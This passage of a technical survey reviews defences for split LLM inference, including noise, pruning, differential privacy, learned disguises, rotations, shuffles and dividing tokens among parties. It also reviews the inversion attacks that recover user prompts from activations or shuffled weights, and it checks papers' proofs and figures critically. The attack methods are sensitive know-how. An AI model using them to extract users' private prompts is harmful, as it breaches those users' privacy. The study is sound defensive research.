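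The provider also loses control of more weights. With two blocks at each end, the device holds 24% of Llama-3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues consider this unsuitable for closed models and propose using open ones, whose weights are already public. They estimate that running one to four blocks locally costs the user about a tenth as much as hosting the full model. Huang and colleagues give the user no weights, and the provider's hardware does all the multiplications that involve them. *PISA*, a method for split fine-tuning, is also designed to protect both the user's data and the provider's weights, but its reported tests use GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks without long written responses.

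## Protecting activations with noise and pruning

A device can also alter its activations before sending them, either by adding random noise or by pruning, which means setting some of the numbers to zero. The alteration has to disrupt an attack more than it disrupts the computation in the server's blocks, which is difficult because both use the same vectors.

In the four-token example, token 4 has the row (0.8, 0.6). With noise of (−0.1, 0.2), the device sends (0.7, 0.8). With stronger noise of (−0.5, 0.3), it sends (0.3, 0.9).

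| Token | Row in the table | Distance from (0.7, 0.8) | Distance from (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.73 | **0.32** |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | **0.22** | 0.58 |

The weak noise doesn't change the server's guess, because token 4 is still the closest. The strong noise makes the server guess token 2. But the server's blocks also receive this vector, which is now closer to token 2, so the model may answer a different question.

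### What differential privacy guarantees

Local differential privacy limits what a randomly altered message can reveal. Suppose the device applies a random procedure M to its input. M satisfies the definition if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(x′) ∈ S ] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no output is more than 1.11 times as likely under one input as under another, so the server learns very little from the output.

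Applied to embeddings, this definition requires the rows for "the" and "pancreatitis" to look almost the same after the noise, which would leave the server little to work with. Mai and colleagues therefore use a distance-based form:

P( M(x) = y ) / P( M(x′) = y ) ≤ e^(η × d(x, x′))

Here d(x, x′) is the straight-line distance between the two rows, and a smaller η means more privacy. Ordinary local differential privacy is the special case in which any two different inputs are the same distance apart (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*).

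The distance-based form only weakly hides which of two distant tokens the user entered. Tokens 4 and 1 in the example are 0.63 apart, so with η = 1 no output is more than 1.9 times as likely under one as under the other. Tokens 4 and 3 are 1.90 apart, which raises the limit to 6.7. If related words have nearby embeddings, the server may still be able to tell that a user named a drug, but not which one.

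When the device adds separate noise to each row, the exponents for the individual tokens also add up over the prompt. For two 100-token prompts whose tokens are 0.63 apart at every position, the limit is e^63, or about 10^27, which is too high to matter in practice.

Repeated uploads weaken the protection further. If the device sends the same conversation again with fresh noise, perhaps because the server's cache has expired, the server can average the copies, and averaging four copies halves the noise. The device can prevent this by storing the original noise and reusing it when it resends the conversation.

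The guarantee also doesn't cover what the server can guess from context. If the surrounding words make "diabetes" 100 times as likely as "asthma", the server can favour "diabetes" whatever the noisy row looks like.

### Split-and-Denoise

Split-and-Denoise, which Mai and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in 2024, applied the distance-based form to a device that runs only the embedding layer. For each token, the device looks up the row, picks a random direction and draws a random length from a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1/η, where d is the width of the row. The mean of a Gamma distribution is its shape times its scale, so

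average noise length = d / η

Each row of the embedding table in BERT Base, an early model for analysing text, has 768 numbers (d = 768). With η = 100, the average noise length is 7.7 and the standard deviation is √d/η, or about 0.28, so nearly all the noise vectors have almost the same length.

The device then shortens any noisy row that is longer than a fixed limit, without changing its direction. This clipping doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it uses no further information about the token. On T5 Large, another early model, clipping improved the scores on three tasks by 7.5% to 15.5% on average.

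The server runs all its blocks on the noisy rows and returns one vector that represents the whole text. The device corrects this vector with a small transformer, D, which takes three inputs: the returned vector e_noisy, the noisy rows X̃ and the noise Z. The server trains D in advance on about 100,000 public texts, to minimise

‖ D( e_noisy, X̃, Z ) − e_clean ‖²

where e_clean is the vector the server would have returned without noise. Only the device knows Z. When Mai and colleagues moved the correction to the server, which had to work without Z, task scores were over 10% worse in almost every case.

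The experiments used BERT, T5 and GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion weights. A nearest-row search recovered less than 1% of tokens from the BERT models when η was 500 or lower, and almost none from GPT-2 at 100 or lower. Accuracy on four sentence-classification tasks fell by about 4% to 5% on average. On detecting duplicate questions, BERT Base scored 0.675 at η = 100, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Three earlier noise methods scored between 0.513 and 0.535.

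It is unclear how much the server contributed to these scores, because the device's correction model can recover the clean text by subtracting the noise from the noisy rows. At η = 0.01, the average noise length for BERT Base is 76,800, and the rows sent to the server had almost no correlation with the originals. The score on duplicate questions was still 0.650, so nearly all the useful information at that setting must have come from the correction model on the device.

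The nearest-row search is also a weak test. Suppose two tokens in BERT Base have rows that are 1 apart, and η is 100. The noise spreads over 768 dimensions, so it typically shifts the embedding by only about 0.28 along the line between the two rows. A server choosing between those two tokens would be right about 96% of the time. The search over the whole vocabulary fails because thousands of other tokens each have a small chance of ending up closer. An attacker who used a language model to narrow the choice to ten candidates would probably do far better than 1%.

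Split-and-Denoise did not cover text generation. Mai and colleagues point out that a wrong token in a generated response would distort the tokens after it, and that one general correction model might not repair the result. They also tried larger models, including LLaMA and OPT-6.7B, but task accuracy still needed improvement.

### Noise against ActInv

Fan and Wang tested noise on deeper activations. The device ran five blocks and added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the output of the fifth. They ran ActInv, their activation-matching attack, on the noisy output. To measure how the noise affected the model's answers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The table shows the attack's precision (the share of recovered tokens that were correct) and the average rating, both for general questions.

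| Noise level | Qwen3-0.6B, precision | Qwen3-0.6B, answer rating | Falcon3-1B, precision | Falcon3-1B, answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 3.14 | 95.8% | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

On Qwen, the noise hid the prompt only at a level that also ruined the answers. On Falcon, the strongest noise ruined the answers and still left the attack with 79% precision. The answers' rating fell just as low on Falcon as on Qwen, so the difference is probably not due to Falcon having larger activations. If it were, the same noise should have damaged Falcon's answers less. Fan and Wang do not explain the difference.

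SipIt was about as resilient to noise. It tests candidate tokens one at a time and tolerates errors smaller than half the gap between candidates. On Qwen3-8B, with prompts cut to a tenth of their length, it scored 90.6 out of 100 with noise of 0.1 and 99.7 without noise.

### Choosing which direction to disturb

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, but noise in some directions misleads an attacker more than noise in others. For example, a layer might double its first input and multiply its second by 0.1. If the device adds 0.1 to the first output, an attacker who works backwards gets the first input wrong by 0.05. Adding the same 0.1 to the second output makes the attacker get the second input wrong by 1, which is 20 times as much error.

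Fan and Wang try to measure this effect with a perturbation amplification factor for each layer. Write J for the layer's matrix of slopes, which describes how small changes in its input alter its output. The factor is the average, over random noise, of

Σ_i | ‖J‖ × cos θ_i / √(σ_i + 1) |

where σ_i is the square of the layer's stretching factor in the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, and θ_i is the angle between the noise, after multiplication by J, and that direction. They intend a high factor to mean that the layer resists inversion.

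The formula doesn't measure this. For a layer that multiplies a single number by s, it gives s/√(s² + 1), which is about 1 when s is 10 and about 0.1 when s is 0.1. The attacker's error is a tenth of the noise in the first case and ten times the noise in the second, so the formula ranks the two layers backwards. The derivation mistakenly divides by the square root of σ_i instead of by σ_i.

Fan and Wang's own check is consistent with this. They replaced each local layer in turn with one that passes its input through unchanged, then reran ActInv. They expected the attack to improve most when they removed a layer with a high factor, but it tended to do better when they removed one with a low factor. The correlation between the removed layer's factor and the attack's score was negative in all four models, from −0.59 to −0.81.

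This also casts doubt on their conclusion that nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid are the weak points of the model. A sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs, so very different inputs give nearly the same output, which should make it hard to invert.

### PriPert

The basic idea, that direction matters, doesn't depend on the formula. PriPert, the defence that Fan and Wang built on it, looks for the change u to the activations that causes the largest error Δ in the recovered embeddings, within a budget b:

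maximise ‖Δ‖ subject to ‖u‖ ≤ b

The recommended version of PriPert is a form of pruning because its budget limits how many numbers change rather than how much each one changes. Plain pruning zeroes the numbers with the smallest absolute values, while PriPert ranks the numbers using estimated slopes of the inverse map from activations to embeddings, keeps the top share unchanged and zeroes the rest.

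The table compares the two methods on general questions to Qwen3-0.6B, again with five local blocks.

| Share of numbers zeroed | Plain pruning, precision | Plain pruning, answer rating | PriPert, precision | PriPert, answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 3.13 | 88.6% | 3.22 |
| 30% | 99.4% | 2.77 | 59.9% | 3.11 |
| 50% | 92.9% | 2.36 | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| 70% | 69.6% | 1.84 | 18.0% | 2.63 |
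| 90% | 27.8% | 1.62 | 3.5% | 2.34 |

PriPert looks better on both measures at every level. It worked less well on Falcon3-1B, where zeroing half the numbers left 58.5% precision and an answer rating of only 1.19. Medical questions were also harder to protect, probably because medical terms have more distinctive embeddings. On Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv still had 49.4% precision on them with half the numbers zeroed.

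The answer ratings are less certain than the precision figures. In a separate experiment with half the numbers zeroed, PriPert is rated 2.36, the same as plain pruning in the table, instead of 2.92. The attack's score is the same in both experiments, so they appear to cover the same model and questions. Fan and Wang also give no rating for answers without a defence.

PriPert takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with 1.0 second for plain pruning. Protecting only names and other sensitive terms, about 4% of the tokens in the medical questions, cuts this to 1.2 seconds. But Fan and Wang used GPT-5 to find those terms, and a device that had to keep the prompt private would need to find them locally.

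One example shows why low precision can be misleading. A user asks why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies or roller coasters while others avoid them. With 70% of the numbers zeroed, ActInv's output is mostly nonsense but still contains "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast", which is enough to identify the topic. With 90% zeroed, ActInv's output is unreadable, but the server's model still answers the question correctly, mentioning both horror movies and roller coasters. The activations must therefore still have contained the question, even though ActInv failed to extract it.

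### Does PriPert's bound hold?

Fan and Wang claim a mathematical guarantee for PriPert that applies to any attack. Under their theorem, the error in the recovered embeddings is at least b/C, where C is the largest slope of the device's blocks between the true and recovered embeddings. If b/C is more than half the distance to the closest other token, then by the same theorem a nearest-row search can't find the right token.

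The first part holds if the device uses its whole budget. The second part is false because the error also has to point towards another token. In the four-token example, the closest token to token 4 is 0.63 away. An error of (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5, which is more than half that distance (0.32), and moves the vector to (1.2, 0.9). Token 4 is still the closest, at 0.5, and token 1 is now 0.92 away. The proof uses the triangle inequality in the wrong direction.

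Even the first part applies only to an attacker who looks for embeddings that reproduce the altered activations exactly. The theorem sets no limit on how often other attacks succeed, such as testing real tokens or training a decoder.

Fan and Wang consider an attacker who ignores the zeroed numbers, and wrongly argue that ActInv already does so because it compares angles. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). The cosine similarity between them is 0.6. A wrong guess that produces (3, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.999 to what the device sent, so ActInv scores it above the correct guess. The zeros therefore push the attack toward wrong guesses, which may explain much of PriPert's apparent success.

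A better attack would compare only the numbers that PriPert leaves unchanged. If PriPert zeroes 90% of a 4,096-number row, about 410 of the original numbers remain, far more than an attacker needs to tell the tokens of a vocabulary apart. A version of SipIt modified this way should recover the prompt almost perfectly if the attacker knew the device's weights. Fan and Wang tested SipIt against Gaussian noise but not against PriPert.

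They did run three other attacks on Qwen3-8B with half the numbers zeroed. The scores are averages of precision and recall.

| Attack | Plain pruning | PriPert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder (Luo and colleagues) | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| Token Basis Selection | 82.0 | 44.9 |
| Two-stage attack with a language model | 95.6 | 46.1 |

The two-stage attack, which uses language statistics, still recovered almost half the prompt. It tests only about 20 candidates per position, so a search of the full vocabulary might recover more.

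The trained decoder's score of 1.9 is hard to interpret because Fan and Wang do not say whether they retrained it on PriPert's output. A decoder that has only seen complete activations would fail when half the numbers are missing. But an attacker with the device's weights could run PriPert on any text to produce as many training examples as needed.

The closest evidence on such attackers comes from Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*. They trained small add-on modules to change the activations so that a decoder, training alongside them, could not recover the tokens. That decoder's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a new decoder trained from scratch on the same protected activations recovered more than 85% of the tokens. The modules had learned to evade one decoder without removing the information from the activations. The experiment did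 not include PriPert, but it shows how much a test without retraining the decoder can overstate protection.

### Rounding at random

DEL, from *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, adapts Split-and-Denoise to text generation. The device again runs only the embedding layer. It then uses a small trained encoder to shrink each token's embedding to a 32nd of its width, which for Llama-3-8B means from 4,096 numbers to 128. Finally, it rounds each of these numbers at random.

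In the one-bit version, the device replaces a number v with either A or −A:

probability of sending A = (A + v) / 2A

If v is 0.05 and A is 0.5, the device sends 0.5 with probability 0.55 and −0.5 with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.05, but a single draw reveals little about v. Increasing A brings both probabilities closer to one half, which gives more privacy. With n bits, the device sends the average of 2ⁿ − 1 such draws.

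The server expands the row to its original width and places 100 extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the user's rows. The provider trains the soft prompt in advance to help the model handle noisy input. At one setting on Llama-3-8B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 16.8 with the soft prompt and 2,739 without it.

The short rows also fix the embedding-only layout's slow upload. At four bits per number, a token takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192. At 10 Mbit/s, a 4,000-token prompt would then upload in 0.2 seconds instead of 26.

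DEL's privacy parameter, μ, compares the attacker's task with deciding whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the row has d numbers between −c and c, then approximately

μ = 2c × √( (2ⁿ − 1) × d ) / √( A² − c² )

For the one-bit example with 128 numbers and c = 0.05, μ is 2.3, so an attacker choosing between two equally likely rows would be right at most about 87% of the time. But the perplexity tests use values of μ from 20 to 60. Even at 20, the guarantee allows an attacker to be wrong less than once in 10^23 tries. The formal guarantee therefore provides almost no protection at these settings, and the case for DEL depends on how well it resists actual attacks.

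DEL evaluates two attacks, one that looks up the nearest row and one that hides each noisy token and has BERT guess it from context. The lookup always did better, so the main results use it to set the noise level. The next table shows how coherent Llama-3-8B's continuations of Wikipedia text were, measured by their similarity in meaning to the real continuation. Without protection, the model scored 0.773.

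| Tokens recovered by lookup | Soft prompt trained on Wikipedia text | Soft prompt trained on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.642 |
| 15% | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.756 |

OPT-1.3B, a small model that could run entirely on the user's device, scored 0.695 on the same test. At the most private setting, the user would therefore get more coherent text without the server. At the settings where DEL is clearly better than the small model, even the simplest attack recovers at least one token in ten. A decoder trained on DEL's noisy rows, or an attack that combined the rows with a language model, would probably recover more.

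DEL also outperforms Split-and-Denoise at classification. With the noise set so that lookup recovered 2% of tokens, DEL scored 0.716 at detecting duplicate questions, compared with 0.673 for Split-and-Denoise.

### Training activations to carry less information

Noorbakhsh and colleagues try to remove information about the prompt from the activations by training. They measure this information with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activations reduces uncertainty about the prompt. The device runs four blocks, each followed by an adapter that compresses every activation to a few hundred numbers and then expands it again. The model's own weights stay fixed.

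The adapters train against a decoder that tries to read the tokens. The decoder learns to lower its own error, while the adapters learn to minimise

λ × ( −decoder's error ) + (1 − λ) × ( model's error in predicting the next token )

A higher λ puts more weight on privacy. The adapter's output replaces the activation entirely, whereas the module in the failed design with the 85% recovery rate only added a correction to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that if the corrections for any two different activations differ by less than the activations themselves do, the corrected activations must also differ, so the mutual information is unchanged.

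The adapters were compared against noise on Llama-2-7B, using a decoder trained from scratch on each defence's output. Each table cell shows the share of tokens recovered and the model's perplexity.

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 33 | 85.1% / 17 | 94.7% / 10 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 76.4% / 46 | 68.7% / 21 | 89.4% / 12 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 17.2% / 2,537 | 26.7% / 4,222 | 56.2% / 903 |
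| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 64.9% / 75 | 61.1% / 32 | 85.8% / 17 |
| Adapters | 63.4% / 90 | 53.7% / 60 | 53.8% / 12 |

The adapters' recovery rates come from a separate set of results. In their own comparison, Noorbakhsh and colleagues list about 51% for all three kinds of text, but elsewhere they attribute those figures to the decoder trained alongside the adapters. With the new decoder's figures, the adapters have a clear advantage only on legal documents. On airline reviews, Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise, gives almost the same recovery rate with lower perplexity.

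The adapters hide rare words better than common ones. At the highest privacy setting, an attacker recovered 88% to 99% of common words and punctuation but 54% to 58% of everything else. In one airline review, the attack garbled the route code but recovered the airline's name. The adapters increased response time by 6% to 8% when the device was a small Jetson board.

Compressing the activations does not by itself remove the information that identifies the tokens. An adapter that outputs 256 16-bit numbers can carry 4,096 bits per position, and identifying one of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15, so any protection has to come from the training. The adapters also contain no randomness, so an attacker who knew their weights could run every vocabulary token through the blocks and adapters and look for an exact match, as SipIt does. Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume that the attacker has those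 weights, but they tested only trained decoders and the two-stage attack.

### Combining several tokens into one vector

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this kind of search much harder. The device runs ModernBERT-large, a separate text-analysis model, instead of the first part of the server's model. The device then averages the resulting vectors in groups of four, adds the same kind of noise as Split-and-Denoise and sends the result. The provider trains a projection layer and a Llama model to answer from these vectors.

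An attacker who tested candidates would have to guess four tokens at once, or about 6 × 10^18 combinations for a vocabulary of 50,000. ModernBERT also uses later words when it processes earlier ones, so the attacker can't start with the first token and work forwards. Neither obstacle stops an attacker from training a decoder, so the noise still matters.

How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on the task. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, noise lowered average accuracy on two medical collections and one legal collection from 93% to 73%. Accuracy on legal questions fell only from 95% to 90%, but on one of the medical collections it fell from 93% to 59%, which is too low for a diagnostic service to be of much use to patients.

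Yoon and colleagues also attacked their own system by training a model to reconstruct prompts from the noisy vectors. In a published example, the prompt describes a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis and a family history of pancreatic cancer. The reconstruction reproduces the format of the question, which is the same across the collection, but describes a 28-year-old woman with asthma.

### Comparing the newer methods

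The three methods have different privacy parameters, so their settings can't be compared directly. Faustini and colleagues, who studied noise during training, make the same point about ε, which they say has no intrinsic meaning across variants of differential privacy. They suggest comparing methods by how well each resists the same reconstruction attack, but no such test exists for these three.

| Method | Attacks tested | Privacy setting | Tokens recovered | Change in quality |
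|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding (DEL) | Nearest-row lookup, word guessing with BERT | Noise set by lookup success | 2% by lookup | Coherence 0.773 to 0.562 |
| Adapters (Noorbakhsh and colleagues) | New trained decoder, two-stage attack | 256 numbers, λ = 0.5 | 54% of medical notes by the decoder | Perplexity 17 to 60 |
| Averaged vectors (Yoon and colleagues) | Trained reconstruction model | Groups of four, plus noise | Patient's details wrong in the published example | Accuracy 93% to 73% |

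DEL's 2% is far lower than the adapters' 54%, but it was measured with a much weaker attack. Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained their decoder on examples of the protected activations, while the nearest-row lookup used against DEL involves no training on the noise. A fair comparison would train the same decoder on the output of all three systems.

In all three systems, the server also generates the response and can read it. The less the noise degrades the model's output, the more likely the response is to repeat what the device hid in the prompt.

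## Protecting activations with secret transformations and trusted hardware

The device can disguise its vectors with a secret transformation that it can later undo, and the server computes on the disguised vectors. This can leave the answer intact, whereas random noise damages it because the server can't remove the noise. The protection depends on whether the server can work out the secret and on what information the disguised vectors still reveal.

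### Why a rotation needs matching weights

A rotation is the easiest secret transformation to understand. The four tokens in the earlier example have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A quarter turn changes every row (x, y) to (−y, x), so the device sends token 4 as (−0.6, 0.8). The closest row in the public table now belongs to token 2, so a nearest-row search returns the wrong token.

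But a rotation turns all the rows together. Write U for the matrix that performs it, and x and y for two rows. The device sends xUᵀ and yUᵀ, whose dot product is

(xUᵀ)(yUᵀ)ᵀ = xUᵀUyᵀ = xyᵀ

because UᵀU is the identity matrix for every rotation. Lengths and angles depend only on dot products, so they don't change. Tokens 1 and 4 are still 0.63 apart, and a repeated token still produces a repeated row.

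The server's weights have to change to match. Suppose a layer keeps the first number and doubles the second, which turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 1.2). If the server applies that layer to the rotated row (−0.6, 0.8), it gets (−0.6, 1.6). The device turns this back into (1.6, 0.6), which is wrong. The server needs a layer that doubles the first number instead. That layer returns (−1.2, 0.8), which the device turns back into the correct (0.8, 1.2). In general, a layer that multiplies by W needs the replacement

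Ŵ = U W Uᵀ

If the model is public, this replacement creates a new risk, because the server has both W and Ŵ and can try to calculate the U that connects them.

### Reflections and shuffles

In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recovered 100% of the input text from embeddings disguised by a glide reflection, which combines a mirror image with a shift. Yukhimchuk and colleagues explain that the attack relies on differences between neighbouring numbers within a row, which the disguise preserves. In a simple case, adding 5 to every number turns (0.8, 0.6) into (5.8, 5.6), but the second number is still 0.2 below the first. The attack can then search for the nearest row by comparing these differences instead of the numbers themselves.

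Other designs shuffle the activations. In STIP (2024), the model's developer gives the user a secret order for the numbers in each row and gives the server weights shuffled to match. Centaur (2024) adds some cryptography but still reveals shuffled activations. Both papers argued that the shuffle is safe because there are so many possible orders, much as Gupta and Raskar had argued about the layers in split learning.

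*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran et al., 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to know how the numbers in a row were shuffled. Like SipIt, the attack computes what each candidate token would produce and looks for a match. It sorts the numbers in both rows before comparing them, so (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3) and still match. Shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't help much either, because only one row depends on the first token alone, only one depends on exactly the first two, and so on.

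They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at six depths in each model. Even when they shuffled both the tokens and the numbers within each row, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts without error. They used a language model to rank the candidates, which cut the average search to about 100 tokens per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes when the activations were not shuffled. *Hidden No More* (2025), the team's later ICML paper on the attack, reports that the attack also withstands some noise-based defences.

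The attack needs the embedding table, which STIP and Centaur don't give the server. But many models use the same matrix for the output head, which the server holds in shuffled form. If a model doesn't, the server can collect embedding rows from repeated requests and build its own vocabulary.

The designers of both systems also argued on statistical grounds that a randomly transformed and shuffled vector reveals very little. Measured by distance correlation, it is, on average, no more closely related to the original than a single number computed from the original with random weights. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number can reveal a lot. In the four-token example, weighting the two numbers in each row by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.66, which is enough to tell all four tokens apart.

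A third system, *PermLLM* (2024), uses cryptography for most of the computation and reveals shuffled values only when it computes nonlinear functions. Thomas and colleagues say that any party receiving those values can apply the attack. But in PermLLM as its designers describe it, the values go to the user, who already knows the prompt. The attack shows that the shuffle is weak, but it would expose a prompt only if someone else received the shuffled values.

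STIP has an even simpler weakness when the model is public. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that the server can recover the secret order by comparing the shuffled weights with the published ones.

### A learned disguise with a good hiding score

A more complicated transformation isn't necessarily safer. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a network with 56 million weights to disguise prompts for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The device looks up the embedding rows, and the network moves each row by an amount that depends on the whole prompt. The server's model stays unchanged, so the network has to learn movements that preserve the model's answers. Training rewards it for doing this and for turning each row away from its original direction.

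The disguise lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 80.7% on 1,490 multiple-choice questions. It made 68 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, mostly on questions where the model had been nearly undecided. Of the 597 correct answers the model had been most confident about, only three changed.

Roopa and Roopa measured how well the network hides text by the share of tokens that a nearest-row search gets wrong. That share was 30.1% on the multiple-choice questions and 59.7% on a set of 96 short instructions. They then attacked the same instructions by first studying how the network disguises text they chose, and recovered all 2,794 content tokens.

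The attack works because the network can change a row in at most 1,024 of its 5,120 directions, so the other 4,096 still contain the original embedding. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the disguise can change only the first number and turns token 4 from (0.8, 0.6) into (−0.9, 0.6). The nearest row now belongs to token 3, so token 4 counts as hidden under the measure. But the second number is still 0.6, and no other token has that value, so an attacker can still identify token 4.

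Keeping the network's weights private doesn't stop the attack. Roopa and Roopa trained several versions of the network and attacked each one using what they had learned from another. The attack recovered every content token in all 42 combinations. They did not test an attacker who can only observe ordinary traffic, nor did they test the disguise with its random noise switched on.

Weakening the disguise to 80% of full strength was no better, since only 1.1% of tokens counted as hidden and 48 answers still changed from right to wrong. The disguise also hid a smaller share of the tokens in longer prompts, with 41.5% hidden in questions of up to 96 tokens, the longest in its training data, and 13.0% in those of 385 or more.

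The network has no secret key, so every user of the same version applies the same transformation. OSNIP, an earlier system with almost the same training objective, gives each user a key. In OSNIP's reported tests, an attack succeeded every time without a key, never with the wrong key, and every time with the right one. A key can therefore help, but the user has to keep it secret for as long as the prompts need protection.

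### Rotating a whole transformer

ConjFormer, a system by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, applies secret rotations to a public model that the user has fine-tuned. The user keeps the embedding table and output head, rotates the weights of the transformer blocks, and uploads the rotated weights to the server. For each prompt, the device looks up the token embeddings, rotates them and sends them to the server. The server runs all the blocks and returns a rotated vector, and the device reverses the rotation before choosing a token. Because the output head stays on the device, the rotation also disguises the response.

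Some parts of a standard transformer don't work on rotated activations. Normalisation layers scale each number in a row by a different amount, so rotating the row first changes the result. ConjFormer instead scales the whole row by one learned number. The nonlinear functions in the feed-forward part also act on each number separately, so that part uses a secret shuffle instead of a rotation. Llama's position encoding allows only certain rotations.

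Models trained from scratch with these changes had perplexity at most 2% higher than the standard versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Existing models modified in the same way recovered their original perplexity within 2,000 training steps. For a model with rows of 4,096 numbers, the rotation takes about 34 million operations per token, less than a tenth of the operations in one block of Llama-3-8B.

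The main attacks estimate the rotation by comparing the uploaded weights with the public ones. ConjFormer gives each block its own secret rotation for queries and keys, so that an attacker can't easily combine evidence from several blocks. But these separate rotations cancel when the attacker multiplies the query and key weights together, leaving only the rotation that all the blocks share. The second attack uses this product and was stronger than the first, though after fine-tuning its ten best candidates included the right token at most 1.3% of the time.

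That result depends on heavy fine-tuning. Without it, the lengths of the rows reveal the tokens, so a user who wants the public model exactly as released gets little protection. The tests of the fine-tuned models also measure perplexity on the medical abstracts used for fine-tuning, which is weak evidence about the models' other abilities.

The server sees the true attention scores and all the distances between rows. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that reusing a key, or letting the server learn the text of some prompts, could allow stronger attacks than theirs. Changing the key means uploading all the blocks again, about 14 GB for Llama-3-8B. The server also needs a separate copy of the blocks for every key, so it can't batch requests from customers with different keys. The scheme therefore suits a hospital or a company with its own model better than a public chat service.

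### Covariant obfuscation

In AloePri (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the device swaps each token for another according to a secret mapping and sends the result as text rather than vectors. The server's model generates its response in swapped tokens, which the device translates back. The server therefore sees neither the prompt nor the response in plain form, and can use ordinary serving software such as vLLM.

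To make this possible, the user disguises the whole model in advance. If the user only shuffled the rows of the embedding table and output head, the server could match them to the public versions, so AloePri also adds noise to both matrices. It then multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel out between layers. It also widens the rows slightly and shuffles the attention heads. Lin and colleagues call this covariant obfuscation, because the data and the weights change together.

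The noise in the embedding table is as large as the typical variation between the table's numbers, but accuracy hardly fell. On DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, scores dropped by at most 3.5% across five tests. Each row's noise stays the same until the user prepares a new model, so a repeated token looks the same every time.

The layers of disguise protect against different attacks. Lin and colleagues tried to recover tokens from the activations and the attention scores that the server computes.

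| Disguise | Recovered from activations | Recovered from attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 40.0% | 87.1% |
| Noise and secret matrices | 0.8% | 87.1% |
| Noise, secret matrices and shuffled attention | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The strongest attack in the paper's main comparison matched the disguised weights to the public ones. It recovered 2.6% of tokens with Llama3-8B and 4.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, but 19.6% with Qwen3-32B and 25.1% with Qwen3-14B, so the paper's headline figure of less than 5% doesn't hold for every model it tested. Recovery of names, addresses and other personal details stayed below 3% throughout. With half as much noise in the embedding table, the attack recovered over 30% of tokens from a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model.

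AloePri also has a formal privacy guarantee, but it is too weak to be useful. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the recommended noise, the theorem's privacy parameter is above 10^11, while a value near 0.1 would mean strong protection. The parameter is lower if the device also replaces tokens at random before swapping them, but then nearly all of the guarantee comes from the random replacement. Lin and colleagues say they aim to resist realistic attackers with limited abilities, and the attack results are better evidence of that resistance than the theorem.

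The frequency attacks on AloePri recovered little text, but AloePri's mapping, like a secret embedding table, becomes less safe the longer a user keeps it.

### Dividing the tokens among several parties

After breaking the shuffling schemes, Thomas and colleagues proposed their own system in *Cascade* (2025). It protects activations by giving each party those for only some of the tokens. It uses no key and assumes that every party has the model's weights.

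Giving a party only some of the rows makes token-by-token attacks much harder. Suppose a party receives only the third, fifth and tenth rows of a prompt. The third row depends on the first three tokens, so the party has to guess all three together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 combinations, compared with 256,000 possibilities for a single token. The fifth row then requires guessing two more tokens together, and the tenth requires another five. None of the party's rows depends on the eleventh token or any later one.

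The protection depends on how the system divides the tokens. If a language model could narrow each missing token to 100 likely candidates, three missing tokens would leave a million combinations, few enough to search, while eight would leave 10^16. Thomas and colleagues report that some divisions resist the generalised form of their attack, and that Cascade also resists trained decoders from earlier work.

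Cascade requires that the parties not pool their data, because together they hold every row, which is all the original attack needs. The operators must therefore be independent, which a user can't easily check. A single company that rented out all the machines could reassemble the prompt.

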